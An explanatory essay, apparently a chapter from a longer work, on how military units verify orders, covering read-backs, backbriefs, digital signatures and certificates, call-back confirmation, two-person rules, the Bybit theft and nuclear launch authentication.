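Even a read-back from the weapon works only if the controller has the right numbers. On December 5, 2001, a US B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American and allied Afghan troops north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and at least five Afghans. It also wounded Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan delegates in Germany chose as interim leader that day.

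In March 2002 Vernon Loeb of the Washington Post reported an explanation from an unnamed senior defense official. An Air Force controller on the ground had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban target. He had already given a Navy jet the coordinates in minutes and seconds, but the bomber's crew needed them in decimal degrees, so he repeated the calculation. Then the receiver's battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own position, as designed. The controller did not know about this feature and gave the bomber his own coordinates. The official described the episode as a training problem.

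This account rests on one unnamed official, but each step in it is plausible. If it is right, a read-back could not have prevented the strike. The crew could have read back every digit from the weapon itself, and the digits would have matched the numbers on the controller's screen.

The rest of a modern attack brief might not have exposed the mistake either. Line 8 gives the direction and distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops. A controller who believed he was sending the enemy's position would describe his own troops as some way off, and the brief would make sense. To discover the error, someone needed information that did not come from the receiver. The controller could have plotted the coordinates on a map before sending them, or the crew could have compared them with a separate report of where friendly troops were.

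### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

Someone can also repeat an order perfectly and still misunderstand its purpose. Suppose the company commander reads back "take the bridge before dawn" without a mistake. He assumes the aim is to stop the enemy from using the bridge, and tells his engineers to blow it up if the company can't hold it. But the brigade wants the bridge because its own vehicles have to cross it that afternoon.

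US Army doctrine has two procedures for finding such misunderstandings. Immediately after receiving an order, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief, in which they tell their commander how they understand the commander's intent, their own tasks and the way their mission fits with those of other units. Later, when they have had time to plan, they give a backbrief to explain how they propose to carry out the mission. In the confirmation brief, the company commander would say why he thought the battalion wanted the bridge, and the battalion commander could correct him at once. If the subject did not come up then, the plan to blow up the bridge should emerge in the backbrief.

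Both procedures are useful because the subordinate has to use his own words. A radio operator can repeat a grid reference without knowing what is there, but a leader who has to explain a purpose will usually show whether he has understood it. These briefs take time, and leaders hold them while preparing an operation, preferably face to face. When a company receives a change of plan by radio at night, there may be time only for a read-back.

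The subordinate can also ask questions, and the commander's answers are evidence about the order itself. The company commander might ask why the attack has to start at four rather than five, or what he should do if the bridge is already down. A battalion commander who has thought about the plan can explain what would go wrong at five, while one who signed it without much thought may have to ask the staff, or may realize while answering that the time makes no sense. Asking what is at the given coordinates and how the headquarters knows can also reveal that they are wrong.

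The answers are weaker evidence of who came up with the order. A good commander can defend a captain's plan because the captain explained the reasons before the commander approved it. A planning program could also supply reasons, and a commander who had read them carefully would answer the company's questions just as well.

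## Verifying a signed written order

Orders for planned operations usually reach a company in writing, with a signature. A handwritten signature shows who takes responsibility for the order. A digital signature also depends on every character of the text, so unlike the reply from a code table, it can reveal that someone has changed a time from 0415 to 0450.

### Signatures on paper

Army operation orders follow a fixed format, which the Army long published in field manual FM 6-0 and now publishes in FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. The heading gives the copy number, issuing headquarters, place of issue, and date and time of signature. A block for the commander's name and rank follows the body of the order, sometimes with a second block headed "Official".

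A commander who signs the original omits the "Official" block because the order needs no further authentication. An authorized representative can sign instead, adding the words "For the Commander". When the commander does not sign, the order shows only his last name and rank, and a staff officer authenticates it by signing under "Official". Army publications use the same layout. The 2015 change to the Department of the Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) has the name of the Administrative Assistant to the Secretary of the Army under "Official", below the Chief of Staff's block.

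The signed original stays in the headquarters' files, so the company normally gets a copy. A forger can easily photocopy the signature or replace a page. A company that trusts a paper order is therefore mostly trusting how it was delivered, for example by a liaison officer whom the company commander knows by sight.

A genuine signature can also cover less than the recipient assumes. Marine Corps University's *7-41 Signature*, a training page, advises the commander to review and sign the basic order but does not require a signature on every annex. It also says commanders commonly sign before the staff has corrected all the discrepancies. A properly signed order could therefore give a start time of 0415 in the basic order and 0450 in the movement annex.

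### Releasing a message

When an order goes out as a message, the releaser's approval takes the place of the signature line. US forces used to record that approval on a paper form, DD Form 173, which had spaces for the drafter's name and for the releaser's name and signature. Once the releaser signed the form, the message center could transmit the text. The addressee received the text and the name of the originating headquarters, but not the signature.

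Web-based systems have since replaced the form. A staff officer drafts the message on screen, other sections comment on it, and a person with release rights logs in and sends it in the headquarters' name. These systems handle organizational messages, which, unlike ordinary email between individuals, commit a command and need a releaser.

The company sees its battalion's name on the "from" line. It has to rely on the system to let only authorized people release messages, and on a battalion administrator to have authorized the right people. The sending system's log should show which account released the message, but the company would have to ask for it. An intruder who got into a releaser's account could send an order that looked the same as any other.

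### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets the recipient check a message without trusting every computer it passed through. The signer has a private key, which nobody else should be able to use, and a public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, the best-known method, both keys are numbers, called exponents, used with a third number, the modulus. This small example uses a modulus of 3233, a public exponent of 17 and a private exponent of 2753.

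1. The battalion commander's computer calculates a digest of the order, a short number that a public formula produces from the whole text. Suppose the digest is 65.
2. The private key turns the digest into a signature. The calculation raises 65 to the power 2753, divides the result by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 588. The battalion sends 588 along with the order.
3. The company's computer calculates the digest of the text it received. If the text is unchanged, the digest is again 65.
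4. The company's computer raises 588 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and gets a remainder of 65. The two numbers match, so the signature is valid.

A reader with a pocket calculator can confirm the last step by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time.

| Power of 588 | Remainder after dividing by 3233 |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 3046 |
| 4th | 2639 |
| 8th | 439 |
| 16th | 1974 |
| 17th | 65 |

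The last line comes from multiplying 1974 by 588. The key's owner chose the exponents 17 and 2753 so that they undo each other. The modulus is 53 × 61, and 17 × 2753 is 46,801, which is one more than a multiple of 52 × 60. Whenever two exponents have that relationship, raising a number to one power and then the other gives back the original number modulo 3233.

Suppose someone on the route changes 0415 to 0450, and the digest of the altered order is 66. The company's computer still gets 65 from the signature, so the check fails. To produce a signature that gives 66, the forger would need the private exponent.

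The numbers in this example are far too small to be secure. Anyone can factor 3233 into 53 × 61 and work out the private exponent. A forger could also reword a false order until its digest is 65, which would take about 3,000 attempts on average. Real digests are much longer. The number of possible results from SHA-256, a common digest formula, has 78 digits, and changing one character of the text changes about half of the digest's bits.

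Real keys are much larger too. The Department of Defense's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2025), which governs the department's public keys, sets a minimum of 2,048 bits for an RSA modulus, or 617 decimal digits. Certificates with keys of that size cannot be valid beyond the end of 2030. The policy's stronger levels require 3,072 or 7,680 bits (about 2,300 digits). Elliptic-curve keys rely on a different mathematical problem and give similar protection with only 256 or 384 bits.

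### The move to new algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Nobody is known to have built one, but in 2022 NSA announced the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, a new set of algorithms for US national security systems. For general signatures, the suite specifies ML-DSA-87, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology standardized in 2024. Its security depends on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. For signing software and firmware, NSA also allows two older methods, LMS and XMSS. NSA's published plan required new equipment to support the suite from January 2027 and the transition to be complete by 2035.

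Quantum computers are in one respect a less urgent threat to signatures than to encryption. An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once he has a quantum computer, but he cannot use it to forge an order for a battle that is already over. Replacing signature methods should still start early because military equipment stays in service for decades, and some of it has the method for checking signatures built in.

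The new signatures are also much bigger. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature. Over a slow tactical link of 2,400 bits per second, the new signature takes about 15 seconds to send and the old one a third of a second. The extra size matters little for a long operation order sent over a headquarters network, but the signature on a two-line order to a company in contact could take far longer to send than the text. The department's certificate policy, dated December 2025, still lists only RSA and elliptic-curve keys in its table of minimum sizes.

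### Certificates, expiry and revocation

The arithmetic shows that a signature matches a particular public key, but not whose key it is, so an impostor could send a false order with his own public key attached. To guard against this, a certification authority, an organization that the recipient already trusts, signs a certificate that names the owner of a public key and gives the dates between which the certificate is valid.

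The company's computer must then check the certification authority's signature using the authority's own certificate, which a higher authority has signed. The chain ends at a root certificate, which administrators install on the computer in advance. No higher authority signs the root certificate, so the department's policy requires it to be delivered by a trusted route. The policy does not accept a fingerprint (a digest of the certificate) posted next to the certificate, because a forger could replace both.

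Under the policy, a root certificate can last 30 years, the certificates of the authorities below it 10 or 6 years, and a person's signature certificate 3 years, whereas a code table lasts hours. An enemy who steals a person's private signature key can therefore use it for up to 3 years, unless someone reports the loss and the certification authority revokes the certificate.

Department of Defense guidance requires applications to check that a certificate has not been revoked before relying on it. They can download a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates or ask a server about a single certificate. The policy gives an authority one hour to process a revocation request. Authorities connected to a network must issue a new list at least daily, and within 18 hours of learning that a key is compromised. If a captain loses his card and PIN at midnight and reports the loss at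 once, an order forged with them could still pass verification at noon.

If a company in the field has no connection, the policy requires the recipient either to reject the certificate or to make an informed decision to accept the risk. It states that urgent operations may sometimes make accepting the risk necessary. The company commander would have to decide whether to trust a day-old revocation list when ordered to cross a bridge.

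A legitimate order can also fail the check, for example because the commander's certificate expired the day before. An enemy could benefit from getting a genuine commander's certificate revoked, so the policy requires officials to authenticate every revocation request. The policy also allows anyone in the card holder's chain of command to request a suspension, which officials can lift once they have resolved the doubt.

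Converting a signed file can also break the signature. The 2021 edition of the Department of Defense policy told recipients to keep the original signed data because format changes after software upgrades often invalidate signatures. If an operator retypes a signed order to read it over the radio, the retyped text has no signature. The original signature also doesn't carry over when a headquarters turns the order it received into more specific orders for its own units. A company can check the battalion's signature on the battalion's order, but that is no evidence of what brigade told the battalion.

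A signature check does not detect that an order is old, so last week's order to withdraw will still pass if an enemy resends it today. The battalion has to include the date and time in the signed text, and the company has to check them. A valid certificate does not show that the signer is entitled to command this company, since officers in neighbouring battalions have certificates too.

### The card and its PIN

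US service members carry a Common Access Card, an identity card with a chip that holds private keys. The policy requires the chip, or another approved hardware device, to generate the signing key, and the key must never leave that device in readable form. Nobody may keep a spare copy of a person's signing key, but the department keeps copies of the keys that decrypt messages so that it can still read its own records if a card is lost.

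The holder unlocks the card with a PIN of at least six digits, so a thief needs both the card and the PIN. The policy tells holders to memorize the PIN and not share it, but a busy commander could still give the card and PIN to an aide. Any order the aide then signed would pass every check as the commander's.

The card also holds a certificate that identifies the card rather than its holder and works without a PIN. It is useful for opening doors but would be poor evidence that a particular officer approved anything.

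Commanders send most operation orders over classified networks, where the card is not used. Users of the secret network have a separate token that works in much the same way. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for such networks, has its own certificate policy for them, and the Department of Defense bars the use of secret-network certificates on unclassified networks.

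### Certificates for offices, devices and programs

The Department of Defense issues certificates to people and to non-person entities, such as web servers, routers and applications. Its policy also allows certificates for roles and groups, so a message can come from an operations section rather than from one officer.

| | Person | Role or group | Device or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the private key | The card holder | A human sponsor, with the members for the keys they hold | A human sponsor |
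| PIN or similar to use the key | Required | Required | Not required |
| Backup copy of the signing key | Not allowed | Not allowed | One copy, if the key is in software |
| Longest validity of the certificate | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

A role certificate can be convenient for a headquarters that works around the clock, because the day and night shifts can sign in the same name. To find out who signed, someone has to check the list of members that the sponsor must maintain and, if the members share a token, the record of who had it.

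The policy does not require a PIN for devices because nobody is at hand to type one. A program with its own key can sign messages without anyone knowing about a particular one. The sponsor accepts responsibility for protecting the key and using it correctly, but does not have to look at what the program signs.

Recipients can tell a person's certificate from a non-person entity's if their software checks for the difference. Every certificate under the policy contains a code for the rules that applied to it, and all certificates for non-person entities must contain one of the codes for such entities. Some of them may also contain a code for people's certificates, if they meet the same requirements. Software that looked only for a person's code could therefore treat a server as a person. If a force gave AI agents separate identities, recipients' software would need to check for the non-person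 codes.

A certificate can also carry a marking called non-repudiation, which indicates that its key is suitable for signatures the signer should not be able to deny later. The 2021 edition of the policy barred the marking on any certificate used for encryption and allowed it on certificates used only for signing or logging in. By its terms, it made no exception for non-person entities, so a program's signing-only certificate could carry the marking, but a server's certificate that was also used for encryption could not.

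The 2025 edition removed this passage and refers instead to separate documents on certificate formats, so readers can no longer find the answer in the policy itself. Its glossary still defines non-repudiation as protection against "an individual" falsely denying an action, such as sending a message or approving information. On a program's certificate, the marking could show at most that the program's key had signed the message, and would not be evidence that the sponsor had read it.

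Even when a person signs, the department claims less than the term "non-repudiation" suggests. Its policy says digital signatures support "technical non-repudiation", which it defines as the contribution of public keys to the technical evidence. An investigator would still want to know where the card was when the order was signed and who else knew the PIN.

### What the signer saw

A valid signature proves that someone or something applied a particular private key to a particular digest. If the digest matches the order, nobody has changed the text since it was signed. The signature does not prove that the commander read the order, understood it or even knew about it, although it is usually reasonable to infer this.

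A valid signature can be on an order the commander never saw. The cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen drew attention to this problem in a 1998 paper on the principle "what you see is what you sign". The commander reads an image on a screen, but the key signs a digest of a file, and the commander cannot inspect the software that connects the two. The signing card has no display, so it cannot show which file the digest came from. If the computer is compromised, the commander could read an order to hold a bridge while the card signs an order to abandon it.

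A milder version of the problem can occur without an enemy. The same file can look different in two programs, or on two computers with different fonts. A document may contain a date that updates whenever someone opens it, or a map that it loads from somewhere else. In each case, the signature can be valid even though the company sees a slightly different order from the one the commander saw.

Plain text reduces the risk because it leaves the software little to interpret. Operation orders are harder to protect because they contain maps, tables and annexes. A separate signing device with its own small screen would help with a short message, but few commanders would read forty pages on it. A second officer who signs after reading the same compromised screen adds no protection.

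The digital signature improves on paper in one way. If the staff finds the conflict between 0415 and 0450 after the commander has signed a paper order, somebody may quietly correct the annex. If a digital signature covers the annex too, any correction invalidates it, and the commander has to sign again. The signature does not reveal a change that a staff officer makes after the commander reads the order but before the commander signs it.

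### Malware and an inserted card

Malware has used smart cards without stealing the keys inside them. In January 2012 the security company AlienVault reported that a version of Sykipot, a program attackers had been using against US defence companies, targeted the type of card that the Department of Defense issues. The program recorded the PIN as the user typed it, then used the card while it was in the reader. This let the attackers access restricted sites in the user's name.

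The private key never left the chip, as its designers intended. But once a program on the owner's computer had the PIN, the card could not distinguish that program's requests from the owner's. AlienVault worked from samples of the malware, which are good evidence of what the attackers built it to do but weaker evidence of what they obtained. The report covered logging in rather than signing orders, but a card that accepts a PIN from the wrong program could, in principle, be made to sign for it too.

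Removing the card from the reader ends this kind of access. The department's policy requires holders to remove cards and store them when not in use, and requires cards to lock again after a logout or a period of inactivity. Both rules shorten the time in which malware could use the card, but neither helps while a commander has the card in the reader to sign.

### A stolen signing key

An attacker who steals an issuing authority's key can impersonate a signer without that person's card. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US report on the case.

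When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, a Microsoft server issues a token, a short signed statement that the login succeeded. The mail servers accept anyone who presents a token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens. Microsoft had intended the key for consumer accounts only, but a flaw in how its servers checked tokens let the key work for organizations' accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group what the Board called "full access to essentially any Exchange Online account" (quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes*, 2024).

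ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021, but its servers still accepted it in 2023. It also says Microsoft first assumed the attackers had got in by ordinary phishing, which tricks people into giving away their credentials. When the Board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had stolen the key.

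The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The victims didn't have to make a mistake, and their passwords and cards didn't protect them because the forged tokens replaced the login.

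The tokens gave access to email, and nobody has reported that the group forged an order. A stolen key from a military certification authority would be more dangerous, because the thief could issue a new certificate in the battalion commander's name and sign orders with it without his knowledge, even while he still had his own card. The Department of Defense therefore keeps its root authorities off every network. It also requires two people to be present when anyone generates or activates an authority's key, except for authorities that issue certificates only to its internal devices. It limits how long each key is valid, but the Microsoft case shows that the limit works only if the computers that check signatures enforce it.

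The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because its analysts noticed unusual activity in their mail logs. The signatures on the forged tokens did not reveal it because they were valid. With a forged order, the equivalent clue would be that the battalion had no record of sending it, which the company could learn only by asking the battalion.

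## Confirming an order by a second route or a second person

A company that doubts an order can ask the battalion whether it sent the order. If the company asks on the net where the order arrived, an intruder on that net can answer in the battalion's place. Out-of-band confirmation avoids this by using a different route, such as a telephone call to check a radio message.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logging in to its online services, defines an out-of-band device as a physical device, such as a phone, that the service can address individually and reach over a channel independent of the one on which the user is logging in. In the familiar version, the service sends a six-digit code to the user's phone, and the user types it into the website. The code links the two channels, since whoever is logging in must also have got the code from the phone.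 NIST wrote these rules for logins, but several of them also apply to orders.

NIST does not accept email as a second route because an intruder may need only a password to read it, and can also intercept or divert it on the way.

### The call-back

Suppose a company receives an order to leave its position and move to the bridge at 0415. An hour ago the battalion told it to stay where it was, so the company commander wants to check the new order.

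1. He holds the order. His soldiers can wake up and load the vehicles in the meantime, because that costs little if the order is false.
2. He looks up the battalion's number in a list that he already has. He ignores any number in the message, and he would not accept an incoming call as confirmation either, since software can imitate a commander's voice.
3. He asks for someone who can answer for the originator, such as the duty officer in the operations section. The operator who handled the message may know only that it went out.
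4. He states the order, including the time on the message and what it directs.
5. He writes down the answer, who gave it and when.

The list of numbers needs as much protection as a code table, because an enemy who gets a false number onto it will receive the confirmation call. NIST treats changing the phone number on file as issuing a new credential, with the same controls, and advises services to check for warning signs, such as a recently replaced SIM card, before relying on a phone. A message announcing the battalion's new telephone number is a poor reason to change the list, especially if a strange order follows it.

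When a company checks an order with its battalion, stating what the order says matters because the battalion may have sent a different one. If the company asks only "did you just send us an order?", the duty officer may say yes while thinking of a genuine message from ten minutes earlier.

Even when the company reads out the whole order, a tired duty officer can agree without listening. NIST has dropped a login method with the same weakness, in which users compared a code on the website with one on their phone and tapped "approve", because too many approved without comparing. It now requires users to copy the code from one channel to the other. A company can get a similar benefit by asking the duty officer "what time did you tell us to move?" and checking the answer against the message, provided the line is secure enough for the details.

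A call-back reaches whoever is at the other end of the telephone. At Da Nang, the Viet Cong used a dead guard's telephone to report a false attack, so calling that telephone back would have reached the Viet Cong. Calling another post at the supposedly threatened end of the base would have been more useful.

### Wire, messengers and lack of time

Allied doctrine already prefers line or courier to radio, but mainly for secrecy. The CCEB tells users to choose them particularly for bulk or routine traffic when the originator can accept a delay. Both routes also suit confirming an order. Breaking into a radio net does not give an enemy control of the field telephone, and he would find it hard to replace a messenger whom the company knows by sight. But an enemy can tap a wire, as the Viet Cong did at Pleiku, and a messenger may need an hour to cover ground that a radio signal crosses at once.

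Asking for confirmation by radio carries the extra risk of revealing the company's position. The CCEB warns that an enemy may send counterfeit transmissions solely to provoke replies, usually to locate the stations that answer. A doubtful order might be one of these, and the company's request for confirmation would then give the enemy the reply he wanted, even if the company never obeyed the order.

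The CCEB lets an originator send sensitive text in plain language if he judges that the delay from encoding it would harm the operation more than plain language would harm its security, though he may later have to justify the decision. A recipient could apply the same test by asking whether waiting to confirm an order would do more harm than obeying a false one, but he is in a worse position to answer because he knows less about the wider operation. The CCEB also notes that stations preoccupied with urgent tactical matters are particularly prone to deception, so a clever impostor will choose a moment when nobody thinks there is time to call.

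### What a second approver adds

A headquarters can also add a check before it sends an order. A two-person rule requires two authorized people to agree before a certain act can be performed. The best-known US military use of the rule is for nuclear weapons, but the Department of Defense also applies it to the keys of most of its certification authorities.

Under a two-person rule, either person can stop the order. Having one person draft an order and another release it is not enough, because the drafter usually can't stop it.

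If an ordinary order needs a second person's approval, that person might notice that the time should be 0415, not 0450. An enemy with one officer's card and PIN would need another officer's as well, and a disloyal officer would need an accomplice. But the second approval takes time, and each approver may read less carefully because the other is reading too. A captain may also be reluctant to reject an order his colonel has just signed.

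A second approver helps most when he checks the order against something the first did not use, such as a map on which he has plotted the coordinates himself.

### When both checks fail together

Suppose two checks each let through 1% of false orders. If their failures are independent, one false order in 10,000 will get past both.

Suppose each check fails in 1% of cases, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause the two checks share. The shared cause defeats both checks in 0.1% of cases. Each check also fails for its own reasons in 0.9% of cases, and both do so by coincidence in 0.9% of 0.9%, or 0.0081%. The pair therefore fails in 0.1081% of cases, or about 11 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the checks shared no causes of failure.

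A third check with the same 1% failure rate and the same shared cause would hardly help.

| Share of failures from the shared cause | Two checks all fail, per 10,000 | Three checks all fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 50.0 |

With a 10% overlap, removing the shared cause cuts the failures of two checks from 10.8 to about 1, while adding a third check cuts them only to 10.0. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared cause is much more common than both checks failing by coincidence. The percentages also describe accidental failures. An enemy will look for the shared cause deliberately, so the overlap may be far larger in an attack than past errors suggest.

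In a headquarters, many things can cause two checks on an order to fail together. A battalion's telephones, chat and message system may all run over one computer network, and an intruder who controls it could alter an order and then interfere with the call made to confirm it. Two officers may look at the same false display, or read the same program's summary of the night's reports instead of the reports themselves. If the summary puts the enemy on the wrong side of the river, both officers can review the order carefully and approve the same mistake.

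NIST allows both channels to end at the same device, provided that the device does not leak information between them without the user's participation. Malicious software on the device could cause such a leak, so a company that receives an order on a tablet would be safer calling from a different device to confirm it.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, although several executives had to approve the transfer. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers but does not explain how they deceived the approvers. That explanation comes from the companies involved and outside analysts.

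Bybit was moving ether, a digital currency, from a wallet whose keys it kept offline to one for everyday use. No single person could execute such a transfer, and the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign off on this one, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), which reprints a New York Times story. They reviewed the transaction on a website run by Safe, a software supplier, and Zhou signed with a separate hardware device. The theft happened in several steps.

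1. On February 4 a developer at Safe downloaded a booby-trapped software project, which let the hackers into his laptop. Safe's statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), adds that they hijacked his session tokens, which let them skip the login checks.
2. The hackers replaced some of the code behind Safe's website. The new code acted only on particular Bybit wallets, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice, as Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains.
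3. On February 21 the website showed the executives the transfer that they expected, but the code sent a different transaction for signature. Bybit (2025) announced the same day that the attack had altered the logic of the contract controlling the wallet and "masked the signing interface".
4. The executives signed, and the hackers took control of the wallet and emptied it. About half an hour after approving the transaction, Zhou got a call from his chief financial officer, who told him the ether was gone.

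Two hours after the theft, Zhou said in a livestream that all the signers had seen the same correct-looking screen. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he signed last and did not check the transaction on the hardware device. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which investigated the theft, likewise said in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. The device gave Bybit a second display that did not depend on Safe's website, but the signers did not use it properly. This may be understandable, since such devices often show complicated transactions as raw data.

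The evidence that the attacker got in through Safe's website is fairly strong. Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and found no intrusion into Bybit's own. Bybit had an obvious interest in that finding, but Safe confirmed it, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe's account of the earlier steps was preliminary and incomplete because the attacker had deleted the malware and the command history from the laptop, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. The claim that every signer saw the same false screen rests largely on Zhou's account, though it fits what the investigators found.

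CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes that many people in the industry had regarded offline wallets and approval by several signers as among the safest arrangements available. The arrangement would probably have stopped a thief who had one executive's key. But all three approvals failed for the same reason. Even if the executives had telephoned one another and read out their screens, they would have agreed on every detail.

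The Wilson Center lists measures that might have helped, including simulating the transaction before signing, imposing a delay on large withdrawals, and checking the raw data outside the website. The simulation and the raw-data check help only if they do not rely on the compromised software. A delay gives people time to make such checks, and it does much less harm to an exchange than it would to a military company under fire.

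### Three questions for the originator

The caller in a call-back can ask about different things, and a truthful answer to one says little about the others.

| Question | Who can answer it | What the answer shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you send this? | The duty officer or message center | Whether the order came from the headquarters | Whether anyone in authority had read it |
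| Did you approve this text? | The releaser or commander | Whether an authorized person agreed to these words | Whether the order is sound, and whose idea it was |
| How did you arrive at it? | The commander and the staff who planned it | One person's account of the reasoning and the sources | Whether the account is complete and true |

When a company asks its battalion whether it sent an order, "no" is usually better evidence than "yes". A duty officer who has sent nothing all night can expose a forgery in seconds. But if an intruder used a releaser's account, the log will show the false order as sent, and an officer who checks only the log may confirm it. The company should ask whether anyone remembers releasing the order.

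Asking whether an order was approved can expose a premature or altered draft, but the caller should also state the details from his own copy. At Bybit, all three executives would have truthfully said they had approved a routine transfer, but they would have answered very differently if the caller had described what the signed transaction actually did.

A caller who asks how the battalion arrived at the order needs more than a yes or no. The commander may say that his operations officer recommended the route and that he agreed. The operations officer may say that a captain prepared three options, and the captain may say that a planning program produced them and ranked this one first. The commander could answer honestly without knowing about the program, so the caller would have to ask each person in turn. A second approver's agreement is further evidence that authorized people accepted the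 text, but the caller would still have to ask these questions, because the second approver may know even less than the commander about where the plan came from.

A company commander also has less standing to ask how an order came about. His superiors will expect him to check that it came from them, but they may take a request for its full history in the middle of the night as reluctance to obey.

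### The cost of delay and of too many calls

A call-back delays genuine orders as well as false ones, and nearly all orders are genuine. Suppose the company commander thinks obeying a false order would be 50 times as bad as carrying out a genuine one ten minutes late. If p is the chance that the order is false, the expected harm is 50 × p from obeying at once and 1 − p from waiting for confirmation, so waiting is better when p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

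An officer who thinks there is a 5% chance that an order is forged should call to confirm it. But if the station first answers a code-table challenge correctly, which an impostor guessing blindly would do only 4% of the time, the chance of forgery falls to about 0.2%, and he should act on the order without calling. If he thinks the enemy has captured the table, a correct reply is almost no evidence that the station is genuine, and he should still call. The inputs are guesses and nobody does this arithmetic under fire, but it suggests that a half-minute challenge is enough for most orders on an open net.

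The harm from waiting also depends on the order. A battery that hears its shells are landing on friendly troops should stop firing before it confirms the report, because a few minutes' unnecessary silence usually does less harm than another salvo. If it is ordered to fire on a place where friendly troops were last reported, it should call to confirm before firing.

Confirming every order would also wear out the people who answer the calls. If a battalion sends ten orders in a night to each of five companies, and they call back to confirm every one, the duty officer receives 50 calls. At three minutes each, the calls take two and a half hours, and he will soon start confirming orders before he has heard the details.

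Attackers already exploit this reaction in computer systems. In what NIST calls "authentication fatigue" attacks, an intruder triggers repeated login requests until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST advises services to limit how many requests they send. An enemy could similarly broadcast a string of doubtful orders to flood a headquarters with calls. A force could reduce the problem by reserving call-backs for a few kinds of order, such as orders to withdraw, orders to cease fire and orders that contradict an earlier one.

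If a company refuses to move without confirmation, an enemy who can't forge an order may still be able to stop it by cutting a telephone wire. NIST requires services that send codes by telephone to offer another method to users who may have no coverage. A company likewise needs a second contact, perhaps brigade headquarters or a neighbouring company that should have received a related order. It also needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for when nobody answers. For most orders, the sensible rule is probably to obey after a fixed time.

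## Orders and alerts that passed authentication and were still wrong

A company that doubts an order can call its battalion. A nuclear missile crew would have a few minutes at most and would rely almost entirely on codes. US forces probably authenticate nuclear orders more strictly than any others, but a recipient can still confirm that an order is genuine without learning whether it is sane, lawful or based on a mistake.

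### How a launch order reaches a missile crew

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, he would consider the advice of the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer) and the commanders concerned. The chapter does not describe any codes, but the Congressional Research Service outlines how the President identifies himself. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, adds details from interviews and earlier research. Many of these details are unofficial because the procedures are secret.

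1. The President chooses a strike. A military aide who is always near him carries a briefcase, the "football", with communications equipment and a book of prepared options.
2. He identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon's command center with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". A machine at the NSA reportedly generates a new random code every day. An earlier edition of the briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), adds that the Secretary of Defense might confirm that the order came from the President, but an officer at the command center could do this instead.
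3. The command center turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.
4. Each crew takes a sealed card from a safe and compares its codes with those in the message.
5. If the codes match, the two officers of a land-based missile crew turn their keys together at the set time. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, even if the other three refuse.

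Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrived, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody could recall them.

The President's card, often called "the nuclear codes", is used only to show that the caller is the President. It cannot launch anything, and it identifies him only while he has it. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from the trash. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. Someone who found the card would still have to reach the command center and convince the officers there.

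The officers at the command center and the crew in its bunker can answer different questions about the same order.

| Question | Officers at the command center | Missile crew |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender hold the current secret? | Yes, from the President's card | Yes, from the sealed card |
| Did the text arrive unaltered? | They can ask the President to confirm it | Probably, since the network has to protect messages against alteration |
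| Is it fresh? | Yes, because they are talking to him | Probably, since the message contains a launch time |
| Is the sender entitled to give the order? | Yes, only the President is | Only if the command center identified him correctly |
| Did an authorized person approve it? | Yes, he gave the order himself | Only by trusting the command center |
| Who conceived it? | They know that military planners prepared the options | The codes give no answer |

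The last row is unusual because nobody hides the answer. Planners at Strategic Command, the combatant command responsible for nuclear forces, update the options, and lawyers review them. The President would normally approve a plan that others had devised long before.

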